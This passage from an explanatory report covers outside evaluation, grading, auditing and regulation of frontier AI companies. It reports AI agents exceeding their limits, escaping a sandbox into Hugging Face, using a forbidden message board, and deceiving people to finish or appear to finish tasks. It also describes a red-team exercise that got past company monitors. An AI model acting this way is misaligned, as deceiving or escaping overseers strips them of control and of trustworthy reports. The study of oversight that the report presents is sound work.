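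The evidence on motive included 44 incidents METR had collected from public documents, private company reports and cheating in its own tests. The total means little because it depends on what companies chose to report and how strongly METR's tests tempted agents to cheat. The details were more useful, and showed that on hard tasks agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

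On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, the way they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. A similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR published in October, also revealed new vulnerabilities. Such exercises can expose a weak monitor even if no agent has ever exploited it.

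Overall, METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

Less than eight weeks after METR published this assessment, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense. The incident is consistent with METR's view that a company can stop its agents if it makes doing so a priority, but OpenAI's on-call staff had traced an alert to the test two weeks earlier and let the test continue. None of METR's three questions directly covers whether a company would make the effort in time. The assessment is therefore better evidence about architectural weaknesses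 than about organisational ones.

### What the companies could keep out

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling the public. If six companies had started and the two with the worst findings had withdrawn this way, the published report would have looked the same as if only four had taken part.

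Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer or regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest monitoring needs the comparisons that METR avoided.

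The pressure on METR comes mainly from its need for access. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can afford to work without company fees. But it cannot make a company open its records, whereas the Chemical Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses.

### Closer access at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to examine the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate.

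The next month METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster improvement matters for safety because it leaves a company less time to test its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or three times.

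Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

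*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in. An evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to show the public why its conclusion is right. It may also have excellent access to records that are irrelevant to the question. For instance, the outside investigators at OpenAI could read agents' transcripts but had no mandate to find out why staff had let the test continue.

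Access to private evidence has allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outside criticism can also lead to changes. In May, METR (2026) judged that the same section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

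The number of redactions is a poor guide to the quality of a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The assessment that had most of its key evidence redacted came from people who had spent weeks inside the company.

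METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, and it was also investigating the break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company was assembling transcripts for METR in August. Both reports could add to these findings, but neither appears to have come out. METR's home page did not feature either one in early December.

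### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies mostly from the outside. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for preventing a catastrophe that threatens humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

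Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey about subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models. Five companies replied. Seven experts then read the evidence and graded each domain from A to F, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

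The table shows the overall results and those for the two domains most relevant to how a company manages risk. On the institute's scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C- |
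| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits.

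### Do grades bring back the faults of a tally?

A panel can consider facts that a checklist would miss. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well as a document, but the reviewers judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company. A count of companies with a written policy would still have included Meta.

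Averaging then loses some of this information. If an overall score is the plain average of six domain grades, a company with a C in every domain scores 2.0, and so does one with three As and three Fs. The second company may be far more dangerous, because good information sharing cannot make up for having nobody with the power to stop a release.

Letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. If one of the seven reviewers had graded it a step higher in every domain, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The grade may therefore have dropped without a noticeable change in how OpenAI manages risk.

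Some of the indicators are themselves counts. Four of the nine in the current-harms domain are benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, including a version of AIR 2024, the test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Others cover a company's public positions, such as whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The panel works mainly from public documents, so a company that has good safeguards but says little about them will probably get a worse grade than it deserves.

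The index ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, citing its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. That same summer, agents escaped from one of OpenAI's evaluations, which lacked monitoring that the company already used elsewhere. The panel could hardly have learned about this gap from public documents.

Its written advice is a better guide to organisational weaknesses than its grades. The reviewers told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before broad internal use, and to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They also noted that outsiders could not tell which body within Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. The grades are more useful for getting a company's attention, much as Hopkins thought BP's bonus worked partly as praise.

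### A proposal for auditing AI companies

METR's reports and the index both depend on information that companies volunteer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system, modelled partly on financial auditing. Independent auditors would get secure access to non-public information, check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

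The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including internal deployments and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole company. This is close to Leveson's argument about systems, but Brundage and colleagues propose audits rather than hazard analysis.

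Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable AI. They want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look more fully at company-wide risks.

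The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. That would require, among other things, ways to verify records that the company or one of its AI agents might have altered. At the first level, an auditor at the bank could read the policy on agents' permissions, but would need to inspect the live accounts to find the one that can approve payments.

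Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, monitor software settings automatically, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases. OpenAI's sandbox shows why this matters, because agents found a way out after the company had tested and validated it.

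The weakest point may be the auditors' independence, because a company that pays its auditor and can replace it the next year has some influence over the result. The proposal therefore includes public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and a body to supervise auditors. Several of the people behind it work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical difficulties but may also gain from a larger role for auditors. They acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, which didn't check the work properly.

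### How companies respond to outside findings

An audit helps only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that AI companies act on outside evaluations. Its researchers reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist organisations had published since March 2023. From these they extracted 1,120 findings, which they narrowed to 211 adverse ones about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

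Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To qualify, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers also found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, but only one had led to binding action.

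The 86% figure does not show that companies ignored 86% of the problems, because a developer may have fixed a flaw quietly, fixed it in the next model without crediting the people who found it, or already known about it. But if repairs are not visible, outsiders cannot tell whether a company made them. Investigators at Texas City could tell that recommended reviews of the blowdown system had never been signed off only because they could see the refinery's records.

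Established industries have procedures for following up on safety findings. After the Chemical Safety Board makes a recommendation, it tracks the response and publishes its reasons for closing the case, as it did with the petroleum industry's standard on process-safety measures. The Belfer researchers similarly want companies to have formal arrangements for responding to findings, fixing the problems and letting someone verify the fixes.

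### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn some voluntary practices into legal duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety and security chapter can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table sorts the main duties on the largest developers by the kind of information each duty produces.

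| Law or code | Reported events | Plans and documents | Examination of practice or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model | No outside audit, but protection for whistleblowers and an anonymous internal channel |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A published safety framework | No yearly outside audit |
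| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to California's | Duties similar to California's | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Outside evaluation of many models, clear responsibilities and a "healthy risk culture" |

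Duties to report events have the same limit as other counts of failures, because most of these duties begin only after something has gone badly wrong. California defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

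Nobody had been hurt when OpenAI's staff saw agents using a forbidden message board in May 2026, so the sighting could have qualified only under the fourth part, and lawyers could easily have argued that it did not. A company could therefore obey the law and never report a precursor like this. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal such problems earlier if the assessments are thorough.

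Published plans let outsiders see what a company has promised and give regulators something to enforce. In California, a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework. But a company can comply with a vague plan without doing much. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

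The European code goes furthest on culture. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. They also agree to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The code's examples include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. A good survey result would be weak evidence, because such surveys only loosely tracked performance at nuclear plants. Records of what happened after staff raised a concern would be more convincing.

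Of the three states, only Illinois requires regular outside examinations. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. If auditors check only that a company has a framework and has filed its reports, the audits will add little to the duties that other states already impose. Auditors who check whether the company followed its framework can find broken promises, but may miss a hazard that the framework leaves out. For example, a framework that covered only released models would have left out the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped. To find that gap, an auditor would have to ask for a list of everything the company's agents were doing and compare it with a list of the activities that someone was monitoring.
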